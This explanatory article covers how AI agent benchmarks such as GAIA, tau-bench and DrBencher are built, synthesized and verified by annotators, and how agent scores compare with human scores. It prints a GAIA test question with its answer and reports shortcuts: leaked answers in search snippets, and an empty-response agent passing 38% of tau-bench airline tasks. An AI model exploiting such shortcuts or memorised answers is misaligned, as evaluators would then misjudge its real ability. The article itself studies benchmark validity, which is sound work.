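# AI agent benchmarks with human-checked questions, and how agents compare with people on them

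## What is an AI agent benchmark, and what does a question in one consist of?

An AI agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI agents. An agent is an AI model that works towards a goal over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or files. A task might be to find a fact by searching through several websites, repair a fault in a program or change a customer's flight. The score is usually the share of tasks that the agent completes. Many older tests of AI models had the model answer questions and compared its replies with an answer key.

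*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used benchmark, and its plain questions make it a convenient first example. It has 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, which variously require browsing the web, reading files, looking at images or just thinking. People wrote all of them, first the research team and then annotators, who are people that a benchmark's makers pay or ask to write, answer or review questions. Mialon and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate the writing and still keep the questions varied and interesting, but many newer benchmarks contain synthesized questions, which a language model writes or a program assembles before annotators check them. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a browsing benchmark about Korean matters, has 100 synthetic questions alongside its human-verified ones.

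Annotators often also provide the human score, which is the share of a benchmark's questions that a stated group of people gets right under stated conditions. On GAIA, the human score was 92%, while GPT-4 with plugins scored 15% in 2023. The difference, 77 percentage points, is the human–agent gap. It had closed by June 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts the benchmark, listed a system on its *GAIA Leaderboard* at 93.36% on the questions whose answers GAIA keeps private.

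### One task, taken apart

One of GAIA's easiest questions concerns a clinical trial on *H. pylori*, a stomach bacterium, in patients with acne vulgaris. It dates the trial to January–May 2018 and asks for the actual enrolment count on the website of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The answer is 90. The annotator who wrote the question also recorded how to get there, in eight steps and eight minutes: search for the NIH, open its site, search for "h pylori acne", narrow the results to clinical trials, open the trial on *H. pylori* and acne, check the dates, switch to the tabular view, scroll down to the number. (GAIA's rule of thumb for its easiest level is at most five steps. The levels are loose.)

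This task, like any other in an agent benchmark, has four components. The *instruction* is the text that the agent receives. Here it consists of the question and a standing prompt that tells the agent to finish with a number, a few words or a comma-separated list, and to leave out units unless the question requires them. The *environment* is what the agent can look at and act on, here the live web. The *reference answer* is the answer that the benchmark treats as correct, here 90. The *grader* decides whether a response passes, and can be a text match, a set of software tests, a model acting as judge, or a person. GAIA's grader is a short program that compares the agent's final answer with the reference answer.

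A defect in any of the four can cause a false failure, where the agent does the task but gets no credit, or a false pass, where it gets credit for a task it did not do.

The acne question gives the wrong dates for the trial. It says January to May 2018, but a copy of the trial's registry record, *Prevalence of H.Pylori in Patients With Acne Vulgaris Acne Vulgaris*, says the study started in March 2017 and ended in March 2018. The annotator may have confused the dates of the record, which was last updated on 2 May 2018, with those of the study. An agent that takes the question's dates literally could reject the right trial and fail. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the record also shows that the 90 participants include a control group of healthy people, so an agent that counts only acne patients would get a smaller number. The question probably rules out that reading by asking for the count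 as the site lists it. A second annotator who answered independently also got 90, which supports the answer but suggests that people can read past wrong dates without trouble and so may miss bad wording. An instruction can also make a question too easy to pass. If this one had asked whether the trial enrolled more than 50 people, an agent could pass half the time by guessing.

The website this question relies on has changed since 2023. The US National Library of Medicine, which runs the trial registry, retired the registry's old site on 25 June 2024, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin article *A Modern ClinicalTrials.gov Website* (2024). The tabular view in the annotator's seventh step was a feature of the old site, so the recorded steps may no longer work as written. The copy of the record from May 2026 still shows the expected answer, 90. If the registry had removed or revised that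 number, every careful agent would now fail the question. Answers can also leak through web searches. A user of Hugging Face's forum reported that Bing had indexed the page with GAIA's public questions and was showing some of the answers in its result snippets. An agent that searches for the wording of such a question can find the answer without doing the work. The acne question has the same weakness because the GAIA paper prints both the question and its answer.

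If the annotator had typed 60 as the reference answer, an agent that read the page correctly would fail, and one that made the same mistake as the annotator would pass. Users have started several threads on Hugging Face's forum with titles reporting wrong answers among GAIA's public questions. The titles alone don't prove that the answers are wrong, since some of these users may have been mistaken.

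Hugging Face publishes the grader's code, so readers can see exactly how it marks an answer. When the reference answer is a number, the program deletes dollar signs, percent signs and commas from the agent's answer, tries to read the rest as a number, and tests whether the two are equal. If it cannot read a number, it substitutes infinity, which never matches. For a reference answer of 90, "90" and "90.0" therefore pass, while "90 participants" and "ninety" fail. "90%" and "9,0" also pass, though "90%" makes no sense as an enrolment count. It is debatable whether "90 participants" is a false failure, meaning a correct answer marked wrong. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) counts a breach of stated format rules as a true failure, and GAIA's prompt forbids units. On that view, the agent found the number but did not follow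 the instructions. Someone who only wants to know whether agents can find information would call it a false failure.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues sort such problems with two definitions. *Task validity* means that a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark's makers want to test. *Outcome validity* means that the grader passes a response if and only if the system completed the task. A trustworthy score needs both. Task validity fails when a shortcut lets a system complete the task without the ability, or when the task is impossible even for a system that has it. Outcome validity fails when a lenient grader passes a response that didn't complete the task, or when an overly strict one rejects a response that did.

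Zhu and colleagues illustrate the first property with τ-bench, in which the agent plays a customer-service representative with a rulebook and a database. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a ticket that the rules do not allow anyone to change, and the agent should look up the booking, see this and refuse. The benchmark counts such a task as passed if the database is unchanged, so an agent that returns an empty response also passes. Zhu and colleagues built such an agent, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks without any knowledge of ticketing rules, while an agent based on the language model GPT-4o passed 35%.

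Their example of the second property is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported faults in real software, where an incorrect repair can still pass the tests used for grading. They also describe a task from WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, that asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, which makes 53, and the language model judging the answer accepted it.

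The line between task validity and outcome validity is less clear than it looks from their definitions. Zhu and colleagues first describe the τ-bench flaw as a failure of task validity, then later in the same paper list it under the checks for outcome validity. Both classifications make sense, because one could fix the benchmark either by changing the tasks or by having the grader require an explicit refusal.

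Task validity also depends on what ability the makers meant to test, which they do not always state. In Mialon and colleagues' own tests, GPT-4 without any tools answered some questions for which the annotators had needed a browser, mostly because it had memorized facts needed along the way. That would be a shortcut if GAIA were a test of browsing, but Mialon and colleagues describe it as a test of general assistance, in which remembering a fact is as good as looking it up. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) is stricter about memory. It raises the possibility that agents guess an answer from memory and search mainly to confirm it, and it tries to distinguish this from finding the answer by search on GAIA and three other benchmarks. In one test, the researchers take away all the agents' tools. In another, on a benchmark with a closed collection of documents, they delete the documents that contain the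 evidence and leave only irrelevant or misleading ones. An agent that still answers correctly in either test cannot have found the answer by searching.

### Why these questions are harder to check than multiple choice

To check a multiple-choice question, a reviewer reads a fixed text and a few options, then confirms that the key marks the right one. The grader compares two letters, and the question will be the same next year. But Mialon and colleagues point out that a model can reason badly and still choose the right option. This is less likely with open questions that have precise answers, but those questions take much more work to check.

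Part of that job has no end date. A reviewer who confirms the acne question today confirms it for today's web. Mialon and colleagues expected GAIA to decay for this reason, and told annotators to rely on sources that would probably last. (Zhu and colleagues nonetheless credit GAIA with a static environment in their assessment, which is hard to square with questions that send agents to the open web.)

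The annotator went through the NIH's home page, but an agent might go straight to the registry, find a third-party copy, or remember the figure. GAIA's grader checks only the final "90", so it treats all these routes alike, including those that skip the NIH website named in the question. Mialon and colleagues decided against grading the route because they saw no simple way to do it when several routes are legitimate. That is a sensible choice, but it means that a reviewer has to consider routes the question's author never took.

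The hardest part to review is how the components fit together, because each can look fine by itself. τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, and it grades by comparing databases. Each choice is reasonable, but together they reward an agent for doing nothing. OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a computer, shows the opposite error. Some of its graders located items on live web pages by their names in the page's code, which stopped working when the websites changed. Zhu and colleagues found that this broke 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section and made one leading agent's score 28 percentage points too low. To find this problem, a reviewer would have had to run the tasks again after the websites changed, because reading the instructions would not have revealed it.

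### Finding an answer and verifying it

These benchmarks are practical because an answer can be much easier to verify than to find. Mialon and colleagues compare their questions to proof of work, a computing technique in which one machine must solve a laborious puzzle and any other machine can check the solution almost at once. In the acne example, finding the answer takes eight steps, but someone who already has the link to the record and the number 90 can check it by opening one page and reading one line.

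*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) reports that on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, the language model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls on average to find a candidate answer and 18 to verify one, a ratio of roughly four to one. The ratio was higher for harder tasks. For human annotators, the ratio of time spent could be quite different, but verifying an answer surely still takes less time than finding one. K-BrowseComp's rules for writing questions are based on this asymmetry. Each question should be hard to answer with a direct search but easy to verify once someone has the answer, and it should have a single answer that does not change over time.

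Requiring a question to have a single answer makes it harder to check. Suppose a question describes a person by four clues. Checking that a given person fits all four is quick, but checking that nobody else does requires, in principle, a search through everyone who might.

Answers are no longer easy to check when the task is to list everything of some kind. If the acne question had asked for every trial on *H. pylori* and skin disease, a reviewer could confirm each entry in a minute, but could confirm that the list was complete only by repeating the search. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) calls this a paradox of such benchmarks. It argues from the nature of the task, rather than from a measurement, that if a listing task is hard for an AI system, it is just as hard for annotators to build the reference answer and verify that nothing is missing. Similarly, in software security, a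 program may be fairly easy to write, but showing that it contains no vulnerability can take a full audit. Benchmarks that depend on easy checking therefore tend to use questions with one short answer, and GAIA and K-BrowseComp both require this.

Even when a question has one short answer, checking the answer takes less work than finding it only if the checker can see it. A checker who knows what to look for may approve a wrong date or miss a second possible answer. In blind re-answering, an annotator answers the question without seeing the reference answer, as GAIA's second annotators did. This tests the question better, but takes roughly as much work as finding the answer in the first place.

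## How are benchmark questions synthesized?

Someone who already has an answer can quickly write a hard question about it. For example, a person who sees a mountain's height in a database can describe the mountain without naming it and ask how high it is, but an agent that sees only the description may need a long search to answer. *AgentSynth* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this advantage information asymmetry, and most methods of synthesis depend on it. These methods differ mainly in whether the model or program that writes the question starts from a named thing, a database, a working computer or a document.

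### Search questions from entities and reasoning patterns

In *ManuSearch*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) built ORION, a benchmark of 310 search questions, 170 in Chinese and 140 in English. They began with seed entities (people, places, works and other named things to ask about) from ten fields, such as music, geography and business. They excluded entities with ambiguous names and required each remaining one to have at least three verifiable numbers or dates, so that questions could involve calculation.

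A language model then wrote questions from these entities using five reasoning patterns. The patterns are arithmetic on facts; reasoning about durations and the order of events; combining conditions; counting or comparing within a set; and placing real facts in an invented scenario. In one scenario question, the height of "Aurora Lab" in metres equals the first three digits of the speed of light plus 200, and the agent is asked where it would rank among the world's tallest buildings in 2024. The agent has to calculate 299 + 200 = 499 and then find a list of tall buildings. Over 85% of the questions use more than two patterns.

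Annotators checked each question and recorded a source for each step of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues also tested the questions on assistants such as ChatGPT and kept the ones the assistants struggled to answer. They made easy questions harder by replacing a well-known entity with an obscure one or by adding conditions. One example asks how many years Pennsylvania had been part of the United States when Robert D. Heaton was born. Most models could answer from memory if the question named James Buchanan, a president from Pennsylvania, instead of Heaton, a little-known congressman.

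The Heaton question also has two defensible answers, because Pennsylvania declared independence in 1776 but ratified the Constitution in 1787. The count can differ by 11 years depending on which date is used. The obscure name makes the question harder to look up but doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

Extra conditions can introduce new ambiguity. Another example question asks which US president signed climate-related legislation and was born 40–50 years before Halley's Comet last returned. The comet passed the Sun in February 1986, and the intended answer is presumably Joe Biden, born in 1942. But Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Donald Trump were all born in the summer of 1946, which is 40 years earlier if only the years are compared and slightly less if full dates are used. If they count, the climate condition has to rule them out, and "climate-related" is too vague to do that. Bush, for example,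 signed a 2007 energy law that raised fuel-economy standards.

Some ORION questions can also be answered without searching. Huang and colleagues ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 on the benchmark without any search tool, and it got 36.6% right. The best commercial search system they compared, GPT-4o Search Preview, got 30.8%. Their search agent, built on DeepSeek models, got 42.5%, so search added only about six points. Questions that are obscure to one model may be familiar to another, and a good part of the ORION score seems to measure memory and inference, although the benchmark is meant to test reasoning over the open web.

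### A computed answer from a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "Nufenen Pass – located in – Lepontine Alps". Lee, Fernandez Astudillo and Florian (2026), in *DRBENCHER*, use Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit, to generate questions that require both browsing and calculation. The questions cover biochemistry, finance, geophysics, history and computer security. Their program works out the answer before it writes the question, and it enforces four criteria:

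- *Verifiability*: the reference answer comes from running code on stored values, never from a language model.
- *Complexity*: the agent has to identify something from clues, look up its properties and calculate with them.
- *Difficulty*: the model that wrote the question must fail it more than half the time.
- *Diversity*: no two questions may be too similar.

Lee and colleagues use Mount Fuji as their running example. The version here follows their steps, with made-up clues and wording.

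The program first asks Wikidata for mountains with numerical properties and gets, among others, Mount Fuji with an elevation of 3,776 metres. It also collects chains of two links that start at the mountain, for instance from Mount Fuji to its national park and from the park to the Izu Islands. It then picks a formula that suits the available numbers, in this case one for atmospheric pressure:

$$P = P_0\,e^{-Mgh/RT}$$

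Here $h$ is the height, $P_0$ the pressure at sea level, $M$ the molar mass of air, $g$ the acceleration of gravity, $R$ the gas constant and $T$ the temperature in kelvin. For air at 15 °C the code returns 64.8 kilopascals, which becomes the reference answer.

Next, a language model turns each chain into a clue. The program drops any clue that the chain or the matching Wikipedia article does not support, and continues only if at least three clues from three different chains remain. In a second call, the model writes the question: "The British diplomat Rutherford Alcock climbed this volcano in 1860, Hokusai made a famous series of prints of it, and it shares a national park with the Izu Islands. What is the atmospheric pressure at its summit, in kilopascals?"

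The program runs the formula again to confirm the answer, checks that neither the mountain's name nor the answer appears in the text, and rejects the question if it looks ambiguous. Then the model that wrote the question tries it ten times from memory and ten times with tools. The program discards the question if the model gets it right in at least half of either set of attempts. Finally, the program compares the remaining questions by meaning and removes near-duplicates.

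Several things can still go wrong with the Fuji question:

- *A second valid answer.* If the national park were the only clue, Mount Hakone would also fit. It is less than half as high, and the same formula gives about 85 kilopascals.
- *Ambiguity.* The question does not mention temperature. At 0 °C the formula gives 63.2 kilopascals, which is 2.4% below the reference answer. Lee and colleagues accept answers within 2%, so an agent that made this reasonable assumption would fail.
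- *A shortcut.* The Hokusai clue alone gives the mountain away, and many models know its height, so an agent could answer without opening a browser. The ten attempts from memory are there to catch this, and the version above might well not survive them.

Running code guarantees that the answer follows from the stored values and the formula, but the stored values may be wrong, or the English question may describe a different calculation. Annotators reviewed 354 finished questions, and they and Lee found faults in 86, which left 76% valid. Outdated or wrong database entries caused 30 of the faults, most of them in finance, where companies file new figures every quarter. Another 24 questions had descriptions that were ambiguous or fitted more than one thing, although all had passed the automatic ambiguity check.

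The language model had invented something in 19 more. Wikidata records that certain compounds occur in certain organisms, for example, and the model wrote that the organisms produce them. In four cases it skipped a link in a chain. Nufenen Pass lies in the Lepontine Alps, which border the Uri Alps, and the model wrote that the pass itself borders the Uri Alps. (In the remaining nine questions, the pipeline had the wrong entity.)

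Lee and colleagues also tried a different model for the difficulty step, using the same generated questions. They report that all 89 questions that passed both versions had identical reference answers, and they take this as evidence that the answers do not depend on the filter. But the answers could hardly have differed, because the questions were generated only once.

After the faulty questions were removed, the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, identified the right entity 86% of the time but gave the right answer only 20% of the time. The listed test settings don't include a browser. The model most often failed by giving a half-remembered figure instead of the exact one, so the 20% is weak evidence of how well an agent that can look figures up would do.

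Lee and colleagues measure a question's complexity by adding the number of entities an agent must identify to the number of properties it must look up. The Fuji question has a complexity of two. Six models averaged 18.8% accuracy on questions with a complexity of two, 11.1% at three and 7.4% at four or more. The measure is crude, but it gives benchmark makers some control over difficulty without relying on any particular model.

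### Long computer tasks from short ones

The result of a computer task is often a state of the machine, such as a spreadsheet saved in a certain folder, rather than a single answer that can be stored in a database. Xie and colleagues generate such tasks in OSWorld's simulated desktop by having a model do them in small pieces. They assign six roles to language models.

Xie and colleagues made more than 6,000 tasks by linking simple ones together, at a cost of about $0.60 for each recorded run. A proposer receives a short description of an imaginary user and suggests a simple task for that person, such as looking up ferry times. An executor attempts it in at most ten steps, and a verifier judges from the screenshots whether it succeeded. If the executor completed only part of the task, a reviser rewrites the task to match what the executor did. A follow-up proposer then suggests a next task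 that continues from the computer's current state, such as putting the times into a spreadsheet, and the cycle repeats. Finally, a summarizer merges the simple tasks into one instruction that leaves out the individual steps. The level of the resulting task, from 1 to 6, is the number of simple tasks merged.

To test whether the chaining matters, they also had the same model write long tasks in one go. They kept a task only if the executor could complete it, since otherwise they would have no recorded solution. They then gave both kinds of task to a stronger agent.

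| How the task was made | Model completed it during generation | Stronger agent completed the finished task |
|---|---|---|
| In one go, easy | 64% | 60% |
| In one go, medium | 33% | 51% |
| In one go, hard | 11% | 48% |
| Chained, level 1 | 65% | 62% |
| Chained, level 3 | 57% | 20% |
| Chained, level 6 | 52% | 14% |

When the model wrote hard tasks in one go, it could rarely complete them, and the few that remained were not very hard. With chaining, it only had to manage one small step at a time, but the combined task was still difficult for an agent that had to plan all of it. This is good evidence that a model can make tasks that it can't do in one attempt.

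The evidence depends on the verifier, an automatic judge that both approves the pieces of each task during generation and grades the agents afterwards. Xie and colleagues compared its verdicts with people's on a random sample of 100 tasks, and the two agreed on success or failure in 88% of cases. They also tested it on altered versions of successful runs. It wrongly accepted 12% of the runs with a small but real failure, such as a file saved under an almost correct name, and correctly accepted 94% of those with an irrelevant change, such as a different window size.

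The verifier wrongly passes 12% of near misses, which matters most when real successes are rare. Xie and colleagues tested 50 tasks per level, and at level 6 the best model without extra planning software passed only two (4%). Both could be near misses that the verifier wrongly passed. Most failures are not near misses, though, and the verifier does not seem to pass failed runs indiscriminately, since GPT-4.1 completed nothing beyond level 3.

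Another advantage of chaining is that each piece of the task is known to be possible, because some system has already carried it out. Methods that combine conditions without first carrying out the task lack this assurance. In *BENCHAGENTS*, Butt, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2024) had model agents generate calendar-scheduling and writing tasks by drawing conditions from a planned range. Only 73% of the writing tasks passed an automatic feasibility check. Some of the others contradicted themselves, for example by requiring content in one position and also in an order that ruled that position out. The system discards such tasks if the check detects them.

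### Questions from documents

*YourBench* (Shashidhar, Fourier and colleagues, 2025) converts any collection of documents to plain text, splits them into passages and has a model summarize each document. Several language models then receive a passage with the summary and write questions, answers and supporting quotations from the passage. A program compares each quotation with the passage, letter by letter, and drops the question if the match is too poor. It also groups questions that mean nearly the same thing and keeps one from each group. Questions from larger groups get more weight, since similar questions from several models suggest that the point is worth asking about.

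The quotation check detects made-up quotations, but it doesn't test whether a real quotation supports the answer. In a human review of about 2,000 questions, roughly 85% were clear, sensible and answerable from the source, though the share varied with the model that wrote them. OpenAI's o3-mini met this standard on 96% of its questions, but they were repetitive. Some models that wrote more varied questions made somewhat more mistakes.

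Validity here means agreement with the document, which is not always the same as truth. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) use a similar method in *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*. One question they marked as wrong asks about the protective films on the Statue of Liberty and on stainless steel. The generated answer says that the film on stainless steel is chromium oxide. This is correct, but the textbook passage says only that chromium near the surface forms an oxide layer. The question does have a fault, because it asks whether "the text" mentions self-healing, which nobody can answer without the passage.

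Questions generated from documents are meant for language models in general, and many can be answered without tools. To make an agent benchmark from them, one would have to hide the source document and require the agent to find it. Every question would then have to make sense without the document.

### The dispute over quality

In 2023, Mialon and colleagues doubted that anyone could automate question writing without losing variety, mainly because ambiguity is often subtle and rarely obvious to the question's writer. For instance, a writer might base a question on a web page but not specify which version. They accepted that a program could generate GAIA-like questions for training, where an occasional question with a second answer does less harm, but considered human annotators essential for a benchmark.

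Two later groups report that synthetic tests rank models much as human-written ones do. Shashidhar and colleagues imitated seven subjects of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, using a few Wikipedia pages for each subject. Each imitation took less than five minutes and cost less than $2. Ranked by their average score over the subjects, the models came out in exactly the same order on the originals and the imitations (a rank correlation of 1.00), although the researchers say they tested eight models and this figure comes from seven data points. Within single subjects the agreement was much weaker, with a rank correlation of only 0.30 across 56 pairs of scores, so the perfect correlation is not a reliable guide to how well the imitations identify the best model for one subject, such as astronomy.

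Majurski and Matuszek compared synthetic and human-written questions on a dozen existing datasets. For multiple-choice questions generated by a mix of five models, the rank correlation for average scores was 0.91. The correlation between the scores themselves was lower, at 0.74 across combinations of model and dataset. For open-ended questions, which are closer to what agent benchmarks use, the rank correlation was only 0.61. They also found that some models included so much detail that the questions became easier, possibly because the detail pointed towards the answer.

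*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* is the most direct challenge to synthesis. In it, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) recreated parts of two reading tests that people had carefully written. DROP has questions that require counting, comparing or calculating with facts in a passage. CondaQA uses sets of slightly different passages to test whether a model understands negation. For example, one version may say that a fire destroyed everything except a guitar and a car, while another says that it destroyed the guitar too. A question about whether the owner could still play the guitar should then have a different answer for each version.

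In one study, researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write questions and altered versions for two existing benchmarks, CondaQA and DROP. They revised the prompts until most of the results followed the benchmarks' original guidelines. One of the researchers then checked a larger sample and judged 72.8% of the generated CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the generated DROP questions valid. Next, 16 language processing researchers compared generated and human-written items without knowing which was which, and they often preferred the generated ones. They judged 65% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, against 58% of the originals. For DROP, the figures were 81% and 78%.

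To compare difficulty, Gill and colleagues used only items that one of them considered valid. They collected answers from three people per question and kept the questions on which at least two agreed. They ran seven models from six families five times on each version. The generated DROP questions were significantly easier for every model. On CondaQA, most models also did better on the generated version, but Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on some measures, and the ranking of the models changed. Researchers had rated the generated questions at least as highly as the originals, so the ratings gave no reason to expect these results.

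In these experiments, the *YourBench* imitation of MMLU was harder than the original, while the synthetic DROP was easier. Difficulty seems to depend on the source material, the prompt and the model that writes the questions, so synthetic questions are probably not inherently easier. Gill and colleagues suspect that the guided steps that made their questions valid may also have made them simple. Their generator dates from April 2024, and their tests involve a single passage with no tools. Agent benchmarks can be made harder in other ways, such as with longer chains of tasks, obscure entities, or a filter that keeps only questions that models fail. Gill and colleagues' results still show that validity and difficulty need separate tests.

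### Why a preserved ranking is not enough

A rank correlation depends only on the order of the models, so it can be perfect even when many questions are broken. Suppose three models would score 80%, 60% and 40% on sound questions, but 24 of every 100 questions have a wrong reference answer that no model gives. The models would then score about 61%, 46% and 30%. Their order would be the same, so the rank correlation with a flawless test would still be 1.00. The ordinary correlation between scores would also be 1.00, because every score would shrink by the same proportion.

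Something similar happened in Majurski and Matuszek's results, where GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Scores on these questions had a correlation of only 0.28 with scores on the human-written ones, but the rank correlation was 0.75. A test that barely separates the models can still rank them roughly correctly, particularly if their abilities differ a lot.

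The order of the models may be enough for someone choosing between two of them, but the gap between people and agents depends on the scores themselves. If people in the example above would get 95% on sound questions and fail all the broken ones, they score 72%, and their lead over the best model shrinks from 15 points to 11. If they instead guess what the broken questions were meant to ask and give the expected answers, their lead grows. Only examining the individual questions can show which has happened.

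### How far later work has overtaken the claim of 2023

Programs and language models now write benchmark questions in large numbers, so Mialon and colleagues' claim is out of date as far as the writing goes. People's first drafts often need work too. When new annotators independently answered GAIA's human-written questions, 68% of the questions needed no changes, and the rest had to be repaired or removed. The share of valid questions was higher for DrBencher (76%) and YourBench (85%), but the tests were not equally strict. Lee and colleagues' annotators could see the reference answer as they judged each question, while GAIA's could not.

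The evidence on variety is mixed. Lee and colleagues found that DrBencher's questions were more spread out in meaning than those of three human-made benchmarks, but DrBencher has an advantage in this comparison because it spans five fields, while two of the three cover only mathematics or science. DrBencher's questions also repeated each other's wording more than those of any of the three.

Mialon and colleagues were right that ambiguity would be hard to remove. Several of the language models in these experiments are now old, and better ones will probably invent fewer facts. But better models cannot correct an outdated database entry by themselves, and a writer with one answer in mind can easily overlook another. Huang and colleagues had annotators verify every question in ORION, and Lee and colleagues' best automatic checks still left 86 faulty questions for people to find.

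## How do annotators verify a question, and what does it cost?

The number of faults annotators find in a benchmark depends on how they check each question. They can answer it without seeing the reference answer, or read the question and reference answer together and judge whether the two fit. To save money, benchmark makers can have annotators check only a sample, using either method, and estimate from it how many faults remain in the rest. The cost varies widely because doing a task once can take anywhere from a few minutes to several hours.

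### Blind re-answering

The annotator who wrote a GAIA question also answered it and recorded the steps, the tools and the time it took. Two new annotators then answered it independently. Mialon and colleagues accepted the question if all three answers matched. If they did not, someone had to find out why. The question still counted as valid if one new annotator agreed with the writer and the other had made a mistake. Otherwise the team repaired the question or, if that was not possible, dropped it.

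Annotators gave 1,246 answers to 623 draft questions, and 68% of the drafts were valid. The share was 75% at the easiest level, 68% at the middle level and 47% at the hardest. The published benchmark has 466 questions. If all of them came from those drafts and the team kept every valid one, it repaired only about 42 of the roughly 200 faulty drafts and dropped 157. This seems to conflict with Mialon and colleagues' remark that most disagreements needed only a simple fix.

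The allowance for annotators' mistakes is necessary because the new annotators gave the right answer to valid questions 92% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, about 15% of valid questions would get a wrong answer from at least one of the two (1 − 0.92²), and a rule that required three identical answers would discard them. But the allowance can also let a bad question through if whoever settles the disagreement blames the annotator when the wording was at fault.

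Blind re-answering is good at detecting wrong reference answers, missing sources and tasks that nobody can do. It detects ambiguity only when people read the question differently. If a question has two reasonable readings and each of two new annotators has an 80% chance of choosing the one the writer meant, both will choose it 64% of the time, and the question will pass. If the chance is 50%, it will pass only 25% of the time. Ambiguities that most people don't notice therefore tend to survive. Mialon and colleagues accept this, arguing that a question which is ambiguous to a perfectly logical computer but clear to people is no problem, because AI systems should understand requests as people do. That is reasonable for a test of assistants, but it doesn't excuse plain errors that people overlook, such as the wrong dates in the acne question.

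This method can't catch some faults. An annotator who does a task properly has no reason to look for a shortcut, and annotators' answers usually don't go through the grader that will mark the agents. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, 28 needed revision after release, and *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) attributes 16 of these to a mismatch between the instructions and the tests.

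Other teams use different numbers of annotators and different rules for disagreements. Paul, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis*, had a second annotator answer each question and kept it only if the two answers were identical. Their tasks involve analysing official statistics from several sources, such as working out which countries' visitor numbers to Singapore had recovered by 2023. They began with 223 data sources, narrowed these to 130 and ended with 120 tasks. This strict rule is simple and means no one has to settle disagreements, but it discards a sound question whenever the second annotator answers incorrectly.

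*WordInferBench* (2026) tests whether agents can infer from a Word document how to edit it. Its annotators first made each edit without seeing the reference. They then opened the reference and rated how clear the instruction was, whether the reference was correct and how well their own edit agreed with it. Nine people worked in three groups of three, and the researchers dropped a candidate if all three members of any group found it problematic. The researchers reviewed split verdicts themselves and revised some instructions and references. They kept 280 of 312 candidates (89.7%). Rating the question after a blind attempt takes little more work than the blind attempt alone, and the annotator can then say what went wrong.

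### Review with the reference answer in view

An annotator who sees the answer from the start can work much faster. In *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding relevant documents and images, annotators saw the question, the options, the answer marked correct and an explanation written by an AI model. They knew the explanation might be wrong, and used their own knowledge to judge whether the answer was right. They spent an average of 10 minutes on each question, including the rest of the labelling, and a second person then took 4 minutes to validate the result.

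This kind of review is good for checking an answer against its evidence. The reviewer can open a source and see that it does not support the answer, or notice that a step is missing from a chain of facts. Lee and colleagues' annotators found the faults in DrBencher this way. Ambiguity is harder to see because a reviewer who has just read the answer, like the writer, knows what the question is supposed to mean.

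Reviewers also disagree about which questions are bad, and a high rate of agreement can hide this. Two raters examined 150 model-written test items for *BenchBench* (2026), a study of automatically generated benchmarks. On the 146 items that both completed, they agreed 97.3% of the time on whether the item had a fatal flaw, mostly because they both considered nearly all the items fine. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in five items, and the published figures imply that both did in only one of those. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce, was only 0.32. Either some of the flaws that only one rater reported were false alarms, or each rater missed real flaws that the other saw, in which case there are probably more that neither saw.

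Gill and colleagues compared generated and human-written questions and showed that a reviewer's approval does not mean a question is hard for a model.

*OKBench* (2025) generates multiple-choice questions from news articles and has annotators answer each one twice, first by guessing without the article and then after reading it. The annotators then see the reference answer and judge whether the article supports it exactly. Correct guesses point to questions that people can answer without the source. These guesses don't show what a language model may remember, so a team would still have to run models without their tools to find that out.

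### When a model wrote the question

GAIA's question writers did their own tasks before anyone checked them, so each draft came with a worked solution and proof that at least one person could finish it. A synthesized question may have neither, and the first annotator to answer it blind may be the first person to try it. Two annotators therefore give a synthesized question two human answers, while a GAIA question had three, counting the writer's. Disagreements are also harder to settle, because there is no writer to ask what the question was supposed to mean.

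The likely faults also differ. When a program has computed the answer, as in DrBencher, a reviewer has little reason to redo the arithmetic. A reviewer who sees the reference answer and the data behind it can more easily notice an outdated value or a question that describes a different calculation from the one the program ran. To find out whether the clues also fit something else, someone has to start from the clues alone or deliberately look for other matches.

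Synthesized questions often share faults, because one bad template or outdated table can damage every question that depends on it. People tend to make different mistakes in different questions. Annotators who notice a shared fault can look for it in other synthesized questions. Shared faults also make a small random sample less trustworthy, because it may contain few or none of the damaged questions.

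### Inspecting a sample

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,076 synthesized tasks to test whether agents know when they need a tool. Some tasks require external tools, some need only the model's own abilities, and hybrid tasks require both. Three annotators with PhD-level training inspected 141 of the tasks, or about 13%. They checked that the description was clear and complete, that the labels were correct, and that the recorded order of tool calls made sense. A task had to meet all three criteria to pass, as decided by majority vote. Their listed checks did not include the final reference answer, which the grader uses to judge whether agents succeed.

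The annotators passed 136 of the 141 tasks, or 96.45%. A different random sample would have given a slightly different figure, and a 95% confidence interval shows how different. The usual textbook formula gives 93.4% to 99.5%, but it is unreliable for shares close to 0% or 100%. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024), in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, advise strongly against it for this reason. The Wilson formula is better suited:

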